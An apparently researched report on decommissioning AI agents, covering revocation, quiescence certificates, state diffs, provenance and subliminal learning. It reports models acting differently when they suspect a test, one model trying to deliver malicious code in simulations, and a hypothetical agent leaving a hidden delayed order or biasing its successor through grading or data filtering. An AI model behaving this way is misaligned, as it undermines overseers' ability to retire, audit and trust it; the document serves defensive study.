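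The system may also recognise the copy as a test. In a separate set of simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main replay results for a similar reason. A model may behave worse than it would in use if it believes nothing is real, or better if it suspects a safety test. In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Both later models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested for safety, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

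In one simulated scenario, Mythos 5 examined a website's security certificate and concluded that it had reached the real site. A scheduled job could make a similar check in a few lines of code and do nothing if the certificate was wrong.

An order that appears in a copy is still good evidence of a job. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model says the situation is simulated, partly because models sometimes say this in real use too. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. The absence of an order is weaker evidence that there is no job, particularly if whoever wrote the job expected a test.

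The evaluator can make the copy harder to recognise as a copy or, as with the cars, run the test outside the laboratory. After the Volkswagen case, the California Air Resources Board told manufacturers that it would use enhanced procedures to test diesel cars. For agent B, the company could let the real server reach the real day 90 while a gate holds every outgoing order until a person approves it. The gate would then be the only sign of a test that the job could detect. But the company would have to wait 90 days for the result and would see only one of the two futures that the paired test compares.

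## Revoking an agent's authority and certifying that none remains

A company that can't find everything agent B left behind may still be able to make most of it harmless. The day-90 job matters only if some system accepts its order, and that system can check whether the sender has permission. If the company withdraws agent B's permission in every system that accepts orders, the job can still run, but its order will be refused. To do this, the company needs a list of those systems, which is usually much shorter than a list of the places where a job could be hidden.

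This approach works only on carriers that depend on agent B's authority. The Northgate memory entry doesn't depend on it, because agent C acts on the entry using C's own permission.

### What each step of a shutdown establishes

Programs usually prove they have permission with a token, a string of characters they send with each request. Revoking agent B's token is one of several things a company might mean by "shutting down" the agent, and each establishes something different.

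| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | One program has ended | Remote tasks, queued messages, timers and credentials that the program passed on |
| Revoke a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, stored copies of the permission, and work already accepted |
| Remove the identity | The agent has no account in the systems that processed the removal | Systems that did not process it, work already accepted, and anything that runs under another identity |
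| Reach quiescence | The withdrawn authority can cause no further protected effect within a stated boundary | Effects that have already happened, and everything outside the boundary |

A protected effect is an outcome, such as an order or a payment, that the company has listed as requiring authority. The rows on processes and tokens follow a comparison by Zhu and Wang, who treat both steps as useful evidence of quiescence, but not proof.

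Removing an agent's identity is more thorough than revoking a token, but the removal has to reach every connected system. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a draft extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and delete staff accounts across many services. The extension would give each agent its own record, so that one deletion could remove the agent and its permissions from every service that supports the standard. The agent would have to be removed separately from any other service.

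### When a delivered revocation has no effect

Large systems often check permissions at gateways, programs that inspect each request before a tool carries it out. To save time, gateways keep copies of permissions, and someone has to update those copies after a revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
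2. A transmitter queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks the message and saves it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing requests.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a stated observation period.

An experiment tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages using eight gateways behind two receivers. Both receivers acknowledged and saved the revocation, but a network rule stopped one of them from passing it to its four gateways. Of 225 later requests to create a file or a database row, 112 succeeded. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and again on a second set of machines.

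The figure of 112 does not measure how often revocations fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had assigned exactly that many requests to the four cut-off gateways. It does show that half the requests can still get through even when the delivery record is complete. Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the first four stages can distinguish a successful revocation from a failed one, since the records may be identical in both cases.

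The results were similar for an AI agent that could react to refusals. The researchers ran ten tasks twice in each condition and revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call. The gateways refused all 31 later calls when the revocation reached them, but when it did not, they allowed 344 calls, which changed data 145 times.

After a gateway applies a revocation, requests it approved earlier may still be pending. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, demonstrates this with Kafka, software that passes records between programs. The test paused a request after Kafka had checked its permission but before it saved the record. Every Kafka server in the test then applied the revocation, and the paused request still went through. Santos-Grueiro fixed this in a test deployment by blocking new uses of the permission and delaying the "revoked" message until earlier requests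 had finished. The fix covers only one kind of write, but it didn't block unrelated requests.

### Deciding which agents lose authority

Before the company can look for unfinished work, it has to decide whose authority is ending. *VERA*'s rule, reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}), which stops only the agents left with no source of authority, needs more care when several delegations end together. Suppose that the network G contains these delegations:

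- The company authorises agent B and a sales agent.
- Agent B authorises a shipping agent (call this delegation e₁).
- The sales agent authorises the same shipping agent (e₂).
- The shipping agent authorises a tracking agent.

If the company withdraws only e₁, the shipping agent still has authority through the sales agent, so

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e₁}) = ∅,

and nobody has to stop. Withdrawing only e₂ gives the same result. But if the company withdraws both,

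reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e₁, e₂}) = {shipping agent, tracking agent}.

A program that calculates each of the two withdrawals on the original network and then combines the answers would stop nobody. This mistake could easily happen if the company retires several agents on the same day. The program has to remove all the withdrawn delegations before it checks who is still connected.

Stopping everything below a withdrawn delegation avoids that error but can also stop shared agents that still have valid authority from elsewhere. In a replay of 500 recorded agent workflows, this simpler rule would have done so in 320 cases. The recordings came from only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times, so the replay shows that the problem is easy to produce but doesn't measure how common it is.

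The rule's result is also only as reliable as the evaluator's copy of the network. *VERA* uses digital signatures to catch forged or missing delegations, but it relies on other software to deliver revocation notices. An evaluator who hasn't yet received the second notice will apply the rule correctly but get an outdated answer.

### Retiring one source of authority, step by step

Once the company knows which agents lose authority, it still has to deal with work already under way. Zhu and Wang's example of a shared worker with two grants, called here the purchasing grant and the sales grant, shows how an operator can get this wrong. Before the purchasing grant ends, work under it puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit. The operator is right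 about all three events, but the worker can still collect the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

Their protocol retires one grant and leaves the other in force. In outline:

1. **Retire the authority.** A permanent ledger marks the current version of the purchasing grant as retired. The same entry fixes a list of every system the grant could reach and every message then in transit under it.
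2. **Block new grants.** From that moment, nobody can use the retired version to issue, delegate, renew or enlarge a permission. Work that already has permission can still act.
3. **Place the fences.** Each system where a protected effect can occur installs a fence, a rule that refuses any later request under the retired version. It makes this check at the last point where it can still prevent the effect.
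4. **List the carriers.** Each system reports the tasks, timers, credentials, reservations and other carriers that depend on the retired version. Every one has to be closed, expired under a trusted time limit, committed before the fence, or reattached to another valid grant.
5. **Balance the messages.** Every message on the list from step 1 needs exactly one recorded ending. Either a listed system accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
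6. **Return a verdict.** A separate verifier checks the evidence and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The fences can't all appear at the moment of retirement. Suppose the company retires the grant at 12:00:00 and the ordering system installs its fence at 12:00:04. An order the system accepts at 12:00:02 will go ahead, and the system must issue a receipt that identifies the order and shows it came before the fence. The system refuses an order that arrives at 12:00:05. A certificate of quiescence can therefore be correct even though a purchase went through after retirement.

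Reattachment in step 4 depends on whether the task needs one grant or both. If either grant is enough by itself, the worker can continue under the sales grant, but only after a fresh permission check and a recorded switch. The switch can't change the remaining task or widen its possible effects. If the task requires both grants, retiring one leaves too little authority to continue. Merely relabelling a purchasing task as a sales task does not count as reattachment.

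Step 5 checks for messages still in transit. One system may truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while a message is travelling between them. The protocol compares the identity of each message instead of the totals, because if ten messages were sent and ten arrived, one might have gone missing while another arrived twice.

The verifier returns "not quiescent" if it finds a specific problem, such as a live task or an order accepted after the fence. It returns "indeterminate" if it finds no such problem but some evidence is missing or contradictory. Neither waiting longer nor a statement from the agent that it has stopped can change either verdict to "quiescent".

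For agent B, this protocol could stop the day-90 order without anyone running the job early. The ordering system would refuse the order because it relies on a retired grant. A certificate would still require the company to list the job or have the server report it. The order would also have to carry the right label. If agent B had saved a manager's password and the job used it, the fence would treat the order as a valid request from the manager. Zhu and Wang exclude this case by assuming that every carrier has a complete record of where its authority came from, and that every protected effect passes through a listed system. Those assumptions are hard to meet for a company that has let agents borrow staff accounts.

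### How the protocol performed

Zhu and Wang wrote down the expected outcome of 17 test cases, and the software matched all 17. The most informative cases involved the same kind of late effect under different controls. In each, a separate worker process had scheduled the effect before anyone intervened.

| Control | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Authority retired, but no fence | 1 | Accepted |
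| Authority retired and fence in place | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, after a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process still holding old information | 1 | Rejected |

The worker acknowledged the cancellation, which would ordinarily count as success, but then sent the effect anyway. Retiring the authority centrally didn't prevent this either until the fence was in place. The scheduled work was otherwise the same, so the comparison supports the claim that the fence prevented the effect.

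A second program, written separately from the first, checked the recorded traces and agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then altered traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message so that it was sent after the retirement, and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering. The second program rejected all 44 because the recorded events no longer followed the protocol's rules.

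The tests ran on local software with harmless simulated effects and involved no supplier, bank or cloud service. They showed that the program follows its own rules in the tested cases. The broader guarantee comes from a proof that depends on the assumptions. The company cannot determine from either the tests or the proof whether Northgate's ordering system can install a fence or report its unfinished work accurately.

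### Outside services that reveal too little

If Northgate won't say whether it is holding any requests from agent B, can't block them and sets no expiry date, the company can't tell from its evidence whether Northgate holds nothing or holds a delayed request that will become an order.

A verifier that certified the first case would therefore also certify the second. So Zhu and Wang require the verifier to answer "indeterminate" for such a service, no matter how good the evidence from every other system is.

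Sometimes a service has the necessary control, but the tool connecting an agent to it doesn't offer that control. Santos-Grueiro gives an example from GitHub, a service for storing and changing software. An application approves one version of a proposed change, but someone may replace that version before GitHub merges it. GitHub's own interface can reject the merge if the version has changed. The tested tool for AI agents didn't offer this check, and in a controlled run it merged a version that nobody had approved. Checking the version again before merging doesn't solve the problem, because the version could still change between the check and the merge.

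When a supplier can't provide evidence, the company could ask for a fence or a final status report, or route all future orders through its own gateway. If no money can leave its bank account without passing a fence at the bank, the company may also be able to certify the narrower claim that agent B's authority can cause no more payments, although Northgate might still ship the paper and send a bill.

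Zhu and Wang also discuss Bounded Agent Closure, a 2026 framework by Moon Lee of the RISU Institute for checking evidence about a retired agent. It organises that evidence under the headings of authority, execution, commitment and operational state. A verifier compares what the company submits with a closure specification declared in advance. The framework doesn't carry out the shutdown itself, so it could check the evidence that the quiescence protocol produces, but it couldn't replace evidence that a supplier doesn't provide.

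### Credentials that lapse unless renewed

Expiry is useful where a revocation message might not arrive. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has given 50 subagents tokens valid for one hour. If an operator stops the main agent, the subagents can keep changing the company's software until their tokens expire.

In Deochake's design, the parent agent regularly issues a signed "heartbeat", and its subagents have to include a recent one whenever they prove their identity. The system receiving the request needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. When the parent stops, nobody has to contact the subagents, because their last heartbeat soon becomes too old. The longest time W for which they can still authenticate is bounded by

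W ≤ W_max + Δ + ε,

where W_max is the permitted age of a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε allows for differences between clocks. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, which gives a worst case of about 40 seconds. An hour-long token lasts 90 times as long. In one test, 49 agents across four levels of delegation all lost access within the bound.

The bound fails if someone steals the parent's heartbeat key, since the thief can keep producing valid heartbeats. Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, assumes that protected hardware holds the key. The scheme also reduces reliability, because healthy subagents lose access when a network fault cuts off their parent, just as they would after a shutdown.

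A lapsed credential would stop agent B's day-90 job if the job had to authenticate that day, but it would not stop an order that Northgate had accepted months earlier for delivery then, because nothing would check the credential again.

Restoring a backup could also undo a revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts heartbeats as one way to cut off a line of agents, but adds protection against replaying old authority after a rollback. The company would need similar protection if it restored a server from a backup made before day 0, when agent B's permissions were still valid.

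### Current practice

Many large companies will soon have to retire agents, if they haven't already. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* cites a KPMG survey from the second quarter of 2026 in which 53% of large US companies had adopted agents. The available guidance includes most of the obvious steps. The Digital Transformation Agency's instructions cover processes, memory and tools, while *Identity Management for Agentic AI* adds removing the agent's identity. Neither offers a test comparable to a certificate of quiescence.

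Delegation between organisations remains especially difficult to revoke. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) reports that the OpenID Foundation, which published the identity guidance, considers revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of delegation that agents can extend offline. The paper also notes that existing systems assume users work at human speed. A minute's delay in revocation could allow 60 unauthorised requests from a user making one a second, and 6,000 from an agent making 100 a second.

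Poor records make it harder to work out what an agent has done with its authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* says that services often log an agent's requests as though the user had made them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 primary sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

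There is little independent evidence on the number of orphaned credentials, which still work after their agent has gone. Kovrr, a software vendor, notes that the security non-profit OWASP ranks improper offboarding as the largest risk from non-human identities. That ranking suggests the problem is serious, but it doesn't measure the share of retired agents that leave a working credential behind.

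Kovrr suggests asking whether disabling the agent would lock out a person, a useful check that requires no product. If it would, the agent has been using that person's credentials. Kovrr's recommended procedure freezes new work and lets existing work finish before revoking credentials. That order suits the planned retirement of a trusted agent. But if the company suspects that agent B has done something harmful, it may need to stop the agent's existing work immediately.

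Halting a model's output is narrower than revoking its authority. It prevents the model from issuing new commands, which is valuable when the model is still choosing actions. But it doesn't withdraw a credential that another program holds, and it wouldn't affect agent B's day-90 job, which doesn't use a model.

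## Comparing state before and after, and tracing where it came from

A fence can block agent B's day-90 order only if the order carries agent B's label. The company can also look for the job itself by comparing what the server held before agent B started with what it holds on day 0. This comparison, called a state diff, shows the job as a change whatever its label or trigger, because the job wasn't there before agent B started.

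### How a state diff works

1. Before the agent gets any access, copy the system's contents to a place where the agent can't write.
2. List every store the agent could change, including files, databases, schedules, accounts, permissions, memory entries and settings in outside services. Work from the agent's permissions, because its logs may leave out some of what it used.
3. Once the agent has stopped, copy the same stores again.
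4. Compare the copies and list everything that has appeared, changed or disappeared.
5. Match each change to approved work or to another known cause, such as a software update.
6. Investigate the rest.

*SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of how coding agents cope with work left by another agent, automates the copying and comparing. It saves every file the earlier agent added, modified or deleted relative to the project's starting version. If that agent saved its work in several labelled steps, the comparison merges them and drops the labels. A state diff likewise shows only the net result. If agent B wrote a script that sent an order to a supplier's queue, then deleted the script, the copies taken before and after would match.

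Logs can fill some of those gaps, but they can't replace reading the stores. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks an agent's changes. According to these instructions, a tool may report only success, omit fields it has saved or hide side effects. If agent B's ordering tool replied "success" after saving one order and setting up a monthly repeat, a log of its replies would not show the repeat.

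### A worked example

Suppose the company copied its purchasing server before agent B started and again a year later. Comparing the two copies shows 2,400 changes. The figures here are invented.

| Category | Changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to agent B's approved work | 1,912 | Orders, supplier records, a reporting script |
| Expected from other causes | 471 | Software updates, edits by staff |
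| Unexplained | 17 | |

An auditor looks into the 17. Nine are temporary files from a program that crashed, four are settings that an administrator changed without making a note, and three came with a supplier's software. The last is the day-90 job, which the auditor has found without guessing a date or running anything.

This worked because the job fell into the third row. If the company's rules had treated every new scheduled job as part of a software update, the job would have been among the 471 expected changes, and nobody would have read it. A safer rule accepts only the files that the update's publisher lists.

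A file can also be fully accounted for and still contain a delayed action. Suppose agent B had put the order in the reporting script instead. A manager approved the script, and it produces a correct stock report every Monday. Two of its 200 lines place an order on day 90. The diff lists the script and the auditor matches it to the manager's approval, but the order still goes out.

An auditor has to read the code to find those two lines. One who reads a random tenth of the 1,912 attributed changes has a 90% chance of missing the script. Sorting the changes by what they can do works better, because perhaps only 30 are scripts, schedules, permissions or rules, and an auditor can read all of those. The rest are mostly records that no program runs, although an agent might still treat one as an instruction, as agent C did with the Northgate entry.

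### What the comparison leaves out

The list of stores may be incomplete. For example, few people would think to include the KV cache, the intermediate calculations that a language model's server often keeps to avoid processing the same text twice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which an operator's system had abandoned one line of work but kept its cache. The leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Such a cache is unlikely to survive until day 90, however.

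Credentials are easy to miss too. On 11 May 2026, malicious code leaked credentials from the software company Grafana Labs. The company replaced all those it believed the attack had exposed but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Three days later, an attacker began using that credential to copy all the company's code repositories, and the company found out from an extortion demand. Its staff then audited 280 connected applications and scanned 1,200 repositories. No AI agent was involved, but a company retiring one has the same problem, because a list of credentials doesn't show which ones are missing.

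If the baseline is taken too late, the comparison misses earlier changes. If the company made its first copy a month after agent B started, a job added in the first week is in both copies and doesn't appear as a change. An older backup, if one exists, may show whether the job was there before agent B started.

The company can also find a change through the comparison but attribute it to the wrong source. If agent B asked someone in IT to create the job, the server would record that employee's name, and the request might even have proper approval. The comparison can't cover changes that agent B made through Northgate's website, because they are on Northgate's computers, where the company can't take the before or the after copy.

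### What provenance adds

A diff shows that an item is new, but not what went into it. Provenance is a record of where an item came from and what it was derived from. A script's provenance might name the account that produced the script, the files it drew on and the approval it relied on, with a digital signature to make later tampering detectable.

With these records, an operator can trace lineage forwards from a suspect file, just as from a suspect memory entry. Suppose agent B wrote a false note about Northgate's prices. A quarterly summary used the note, a reordering rule used the summary, and two scripts apply the rule:

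note → summary → rule → two scripts.

The operator follows the arrows and finds four descendants to check, although only the summary mentions the note. The same search also works for training data, but is harder.

The search can fail if a single arrow is missing. For example, if an employee retyped a price from the summary into a spreadsheet, no record connects the spreadsheet to the note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* observes that attack and recovery carry different burdens of proof. Finding one route by which the note affects an order proves that the note has influence, but a claim of full recovery has to cover every place where that influence might later act.

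Software publishers have the most developed standards for provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for tracing a finished program back to its source code. A related framework, in-toto, provides a format for signed statements about how a piece of software was made. As its maintainers explain on SLSA's blog, in-toto also defines procedures for checking those statements, including kinds that SLSA provenance doesn't cover. For example, a publisher could require a signed code review as well as a signed build record.

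### What a signature does not show

The attack that reached Grafana Labs came through TanStack, a family of widely used software packages. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid signatures. They submitted a proposed change that TanStack's automated system ran. Their code altered a shared cache, which the official release process later loaded. There, the code took a token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

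The signed records contained the correct builder, repository and release process, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The customer could not have learned from the records that someone else's code had been running inside the process.

SLSA's second level requires a hosted build service that authenticates its records. The third level also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one can't alter another's cache or reach the signing keys. The service that built TanStack's packages did not meet the third level, which would have blocked this attack. Both release runs that published malicious packages failed, so a simple alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

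Isolation still would not make a harmful program safe. SLSA's specification does not cover organisations that deliberately publish malicious software, and it does not assess the quality of the code. If agent B wrote the reporting script, a perfect provenance record would show that agent B wrote it with a manager's approval and that nobody has altered it since. The signature would cover all 200 lines, including the two for day 90.

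Cleaning up after the attack was also risky. According to the headline of Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026), the malware "punishes you for revoking your token", so revocation acts as a trigger, much as the loss of an account did in Davis Lu's case.

### A change that survives outside the source code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the form a computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, often written in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next.

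Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) gives a harmless example of what this allows. A programmer wants the C compiler to recognise a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler doesn't know the symbol, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still translates \v correctly, because the executable that compiles it inserts the number.

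Thompson used the same property to hide an attack:

1. He altered the compiler's source so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it would add a second password known to him.
2. He added another rule. When the compiler recognised its own source code, it would insert both rules into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both rules from the source.

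Anyone who now compiles the clean source with the official compiler gets another compromised compiler, and anyone who compiles the login program gets one that accepts Thompson's password. Reading the source code of either program does not reveal the tampering.

A state diff that covers only source code would miss this. A diff that includes executables would show a changed compiler, but executables change whenever someone compiles them, so an auditor would probably mark the change as expected. A provenance record would be no more helpful, because it would accurately show that the official compiler built the new one from clean source.

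If agent B had been able to modify the tools that build the company's software, its influence could persist in the same way. The company might delete every file agent B wrote, rebuild its purchasing program from reviewed source code, and still end up with the day-90 order.

### Diverse double-compiling

David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect such an attack, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. It needs a second compiler, T, that can compile the suspect compiler's source code. Write c(s, K) for the executable that results from compiling source s with compiler K. In the simplest case, the suspect executable A is supposed to be what A's own source s produces when compiled with itself. The tester computes

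stage 1 = c(s, T),

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1),

and checks whether stage 2 is identical to A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely translate a large program into the same executable. But if A does only what s specifies, stage 1 and A should produce the same output from the same input, so compiling s with either one should produce A. If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, it inserts them into the new executable when it compiles s. T doesn't contain them, so neither does stage 1 or stage 2, and stage 2 won't match A.

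Wheeler gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the results contain nothing that would affect this test. T may have other faults, and it can be very slow.
- T interprets the programming language in the way that s requires.
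- The compiler described by s always produces the same output from the same input.

A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source code to check that it is harmless. An unrecorded build setting can cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack. Wheeler therefore recommends first checking that A can reproduce itself, and reports that this check often fails because organisations haven't recorded everything that went into the original build.

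The company could do the same with its purchasing program by rebuilding it with tools agent B never had access to. This would be much harder with a language model. Two training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, so a mismatch would mean little.

### Cleaning or rebuilding

After a diff, the company can remove the changes it considers harmful, or it can wipe the server and rebuild it from the baseline. The first option leaves in place anything harmful that the auditor failed to recognise. Rebuilding removes that too, if the baseline predates agent B's work and agent B had no access to the rebuilding tools.

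Replacing the server, like restoring an old memory store, loses everything useful added since. The company needs its order history and supplier records back, but each item it restores could bring back a carrier. Copying all 1,912 attributed changes onto the new server would also copy the reporting script. A more careful company would restore the records as plain data, have someone rewrite the scripts, and reinstall the year's security updates from their publishers. It would also keep an offline image of the old server as evidence.

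Rebuilding a server doesn't undo changes an agent made outside it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring the local machine removes the report but leaves the database changed. Their system records a compensating action for each remote change it supports, for instance by saving a database row's old values as the agent overwrites them. In their tests, this and the local copying together added at most 3% to task time. But the system has to be running while the agent works, and some actions can't be undone.

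Restoring an earlier state can cause new effects. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays someone $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, so the agent pays again. Banks normally catch repeated payments by their reference number, but the restored agent makes up a new number, so the bank treats the second payment as a separate transaction. In tests with a simulated bank, the duplicate payment went through in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without.

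Zheng and colleagues also restored an agent to the moment after it had received a single-use approval. The agent could use the approval again if the receiving service checked only the signature, but not if the service kept its own list of used approvals. The tests were small and used one model. A broader study, *Safe to Resume?* (2026), found that recovery failures were common in 1,735 runs across five systems for saving and restoring agents.

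If the purchasing server's baseline contains a queue of old orders, the rebuilt server may send them again when it starts. The company should start it without a network connection and compare its queues with the suppliers' records before reconnecting it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that none of the several recovery systems it considers removes the need to check what outside services have already accepted.

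A rebuild does not affect the contract with Northgate, a credential that agent B passed to someone else, or the manager's memory of agent B's advice. There has also been little research on recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Official guidance on retirement

Governments' instructions for retiring AI systems are most specific about hardware and records. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires agencies to define which components they are shutting down, analyse what depends on them and tell the people affected. Agencies must then wipe servers, storage devices and network components, and end the associated cloud services so that no data remains there. They must also write a final report and keep the records needed for later audits.

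The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers retirement in one item of its AI Risk Management Framework, Govern 1.7, which calls for processes to decommission AI systems safely. In the accompanying playbook, NIST warns against deleting systems indiscriminately, because a retired system may matter to a later investigation. It suggests that organisations consider the systems upstream and downstream of the retired one, and decide where to store it and for how long. These suggestions are voluntary, and NIST is revising the framework. In early 2026, it also launched a programme on standards for AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

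The NIST playbook's examples of material to preserve include usernames and passwords that someone would need to run the old system again. If those passwords still work, the archive is itself a carrier. The company can keep them as evidence, but it should first make sure that no live system accepts them.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends a register of every agent's owner and dependencies, and an automated retirement procedure that removes resources, revokes permissions and notifies dependent systems. Such a register would help the company list the stores that agent B could change, but only if someone kept it up to date.

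None of this guidance includes copying the system's state before an agent starts work, and by the time organisations retire the agent it is too late to make that copy. AWS recommends a standard setup procedure for each new agent, which would be a natural place to add that step.

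## Influence carried into later models through training

If the company deleted agent B's model and rebuilt the purchasing server, agent B's influence would remain in any model that agent B had helped train. The next model might have imitated agent B's replies, or learned from examples that agent B labelled or graded. Agent B might also have written the code that prepared the data and ran the training. Any of these could lead agent C to prefer Northgate. A state diff would show only a new file of weights, which the company would expect after training a model.

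### From a list of numbers to a changed model

Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The model that produces the output is the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, give an example:

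1. The researchers give the teacher the instruction "My favorite color is emerald."
2. They ask it for something unrelated, such as ten whole numbers from 0 to 99, and discard any reply that has the wrong format or mentions the trait.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. This student never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite colour.

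The student often becomes more likely to name the teacher's colour or a similar one. When the teacher's colour was emerald, the probability of "green" grew by a larger factor than the probability of "emerald". In 75% of 900 combinations of trait and set-up, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. An auditor who checks agent C only for a preference for Northgate could therefore miss a new preference for a similar supplier.

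The influence a model passes on through training can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model instructed to love a certain animal. The student then named that animal almost every time.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that the teacher and student share. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the mathematics for a simple network. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about JΔ. Training the student to remove that difference moves its weights, at the first step,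 in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so whatever the training inputs are about, the first step either moves the student towards the teacher or is neutral. In one of Cloud and colleagues' demonstrations, a teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, and could then recognise digits with accuracy well above chance.

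A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between language models with independent starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo found it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), but it was much weaker. They trained small models on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared each student with controls trained on lists from an unbiased model.

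| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia-160M models. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so ordinary distillation might transfer less.

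Basing agent C on an unrelated model would therefore reduce this risk without removing it. The company would also have to be sure that the models were unrelated. Tang and colleagues found that some published models supposedly made with different starting weights had actually been made with the same ones.

### Influence through grading and selection

A different starting point gives less protection when the old model grades the new model's text. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied only probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

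Removing the sensitive word from the grades may not help either. Madl excluded the name of a commercial organisation from everything the student learned to match. The student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of related tokens. If agent B graded agent C's training examples, deleting "Northgate" from the grades could leave the preference in place.

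A preliminary result suggests that an agent could influence its successor just by choosing which genuine records to keep, without writing or grading anything. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with truly random numbers and no teacher. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards or away from naming a certain animal as its favourite, then left some of the numbers that would push it away out of the training data. This changed the model's stated favourite.

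An agent that writes the training code could make the same choice inside a filter that looks like routine data cleaning. Every remaining record would be authentic, so an auditor would have to examine what the filter removed.

### What inspecting the data can reveal

Subliminal learning is the clearest case of influence that a person can't find by reading the data. Hadley and Gultepe note that Cloud and colleagues also asked language models to judge the data and showed it to a model as examples in a prompt, but neither method identified the trait.

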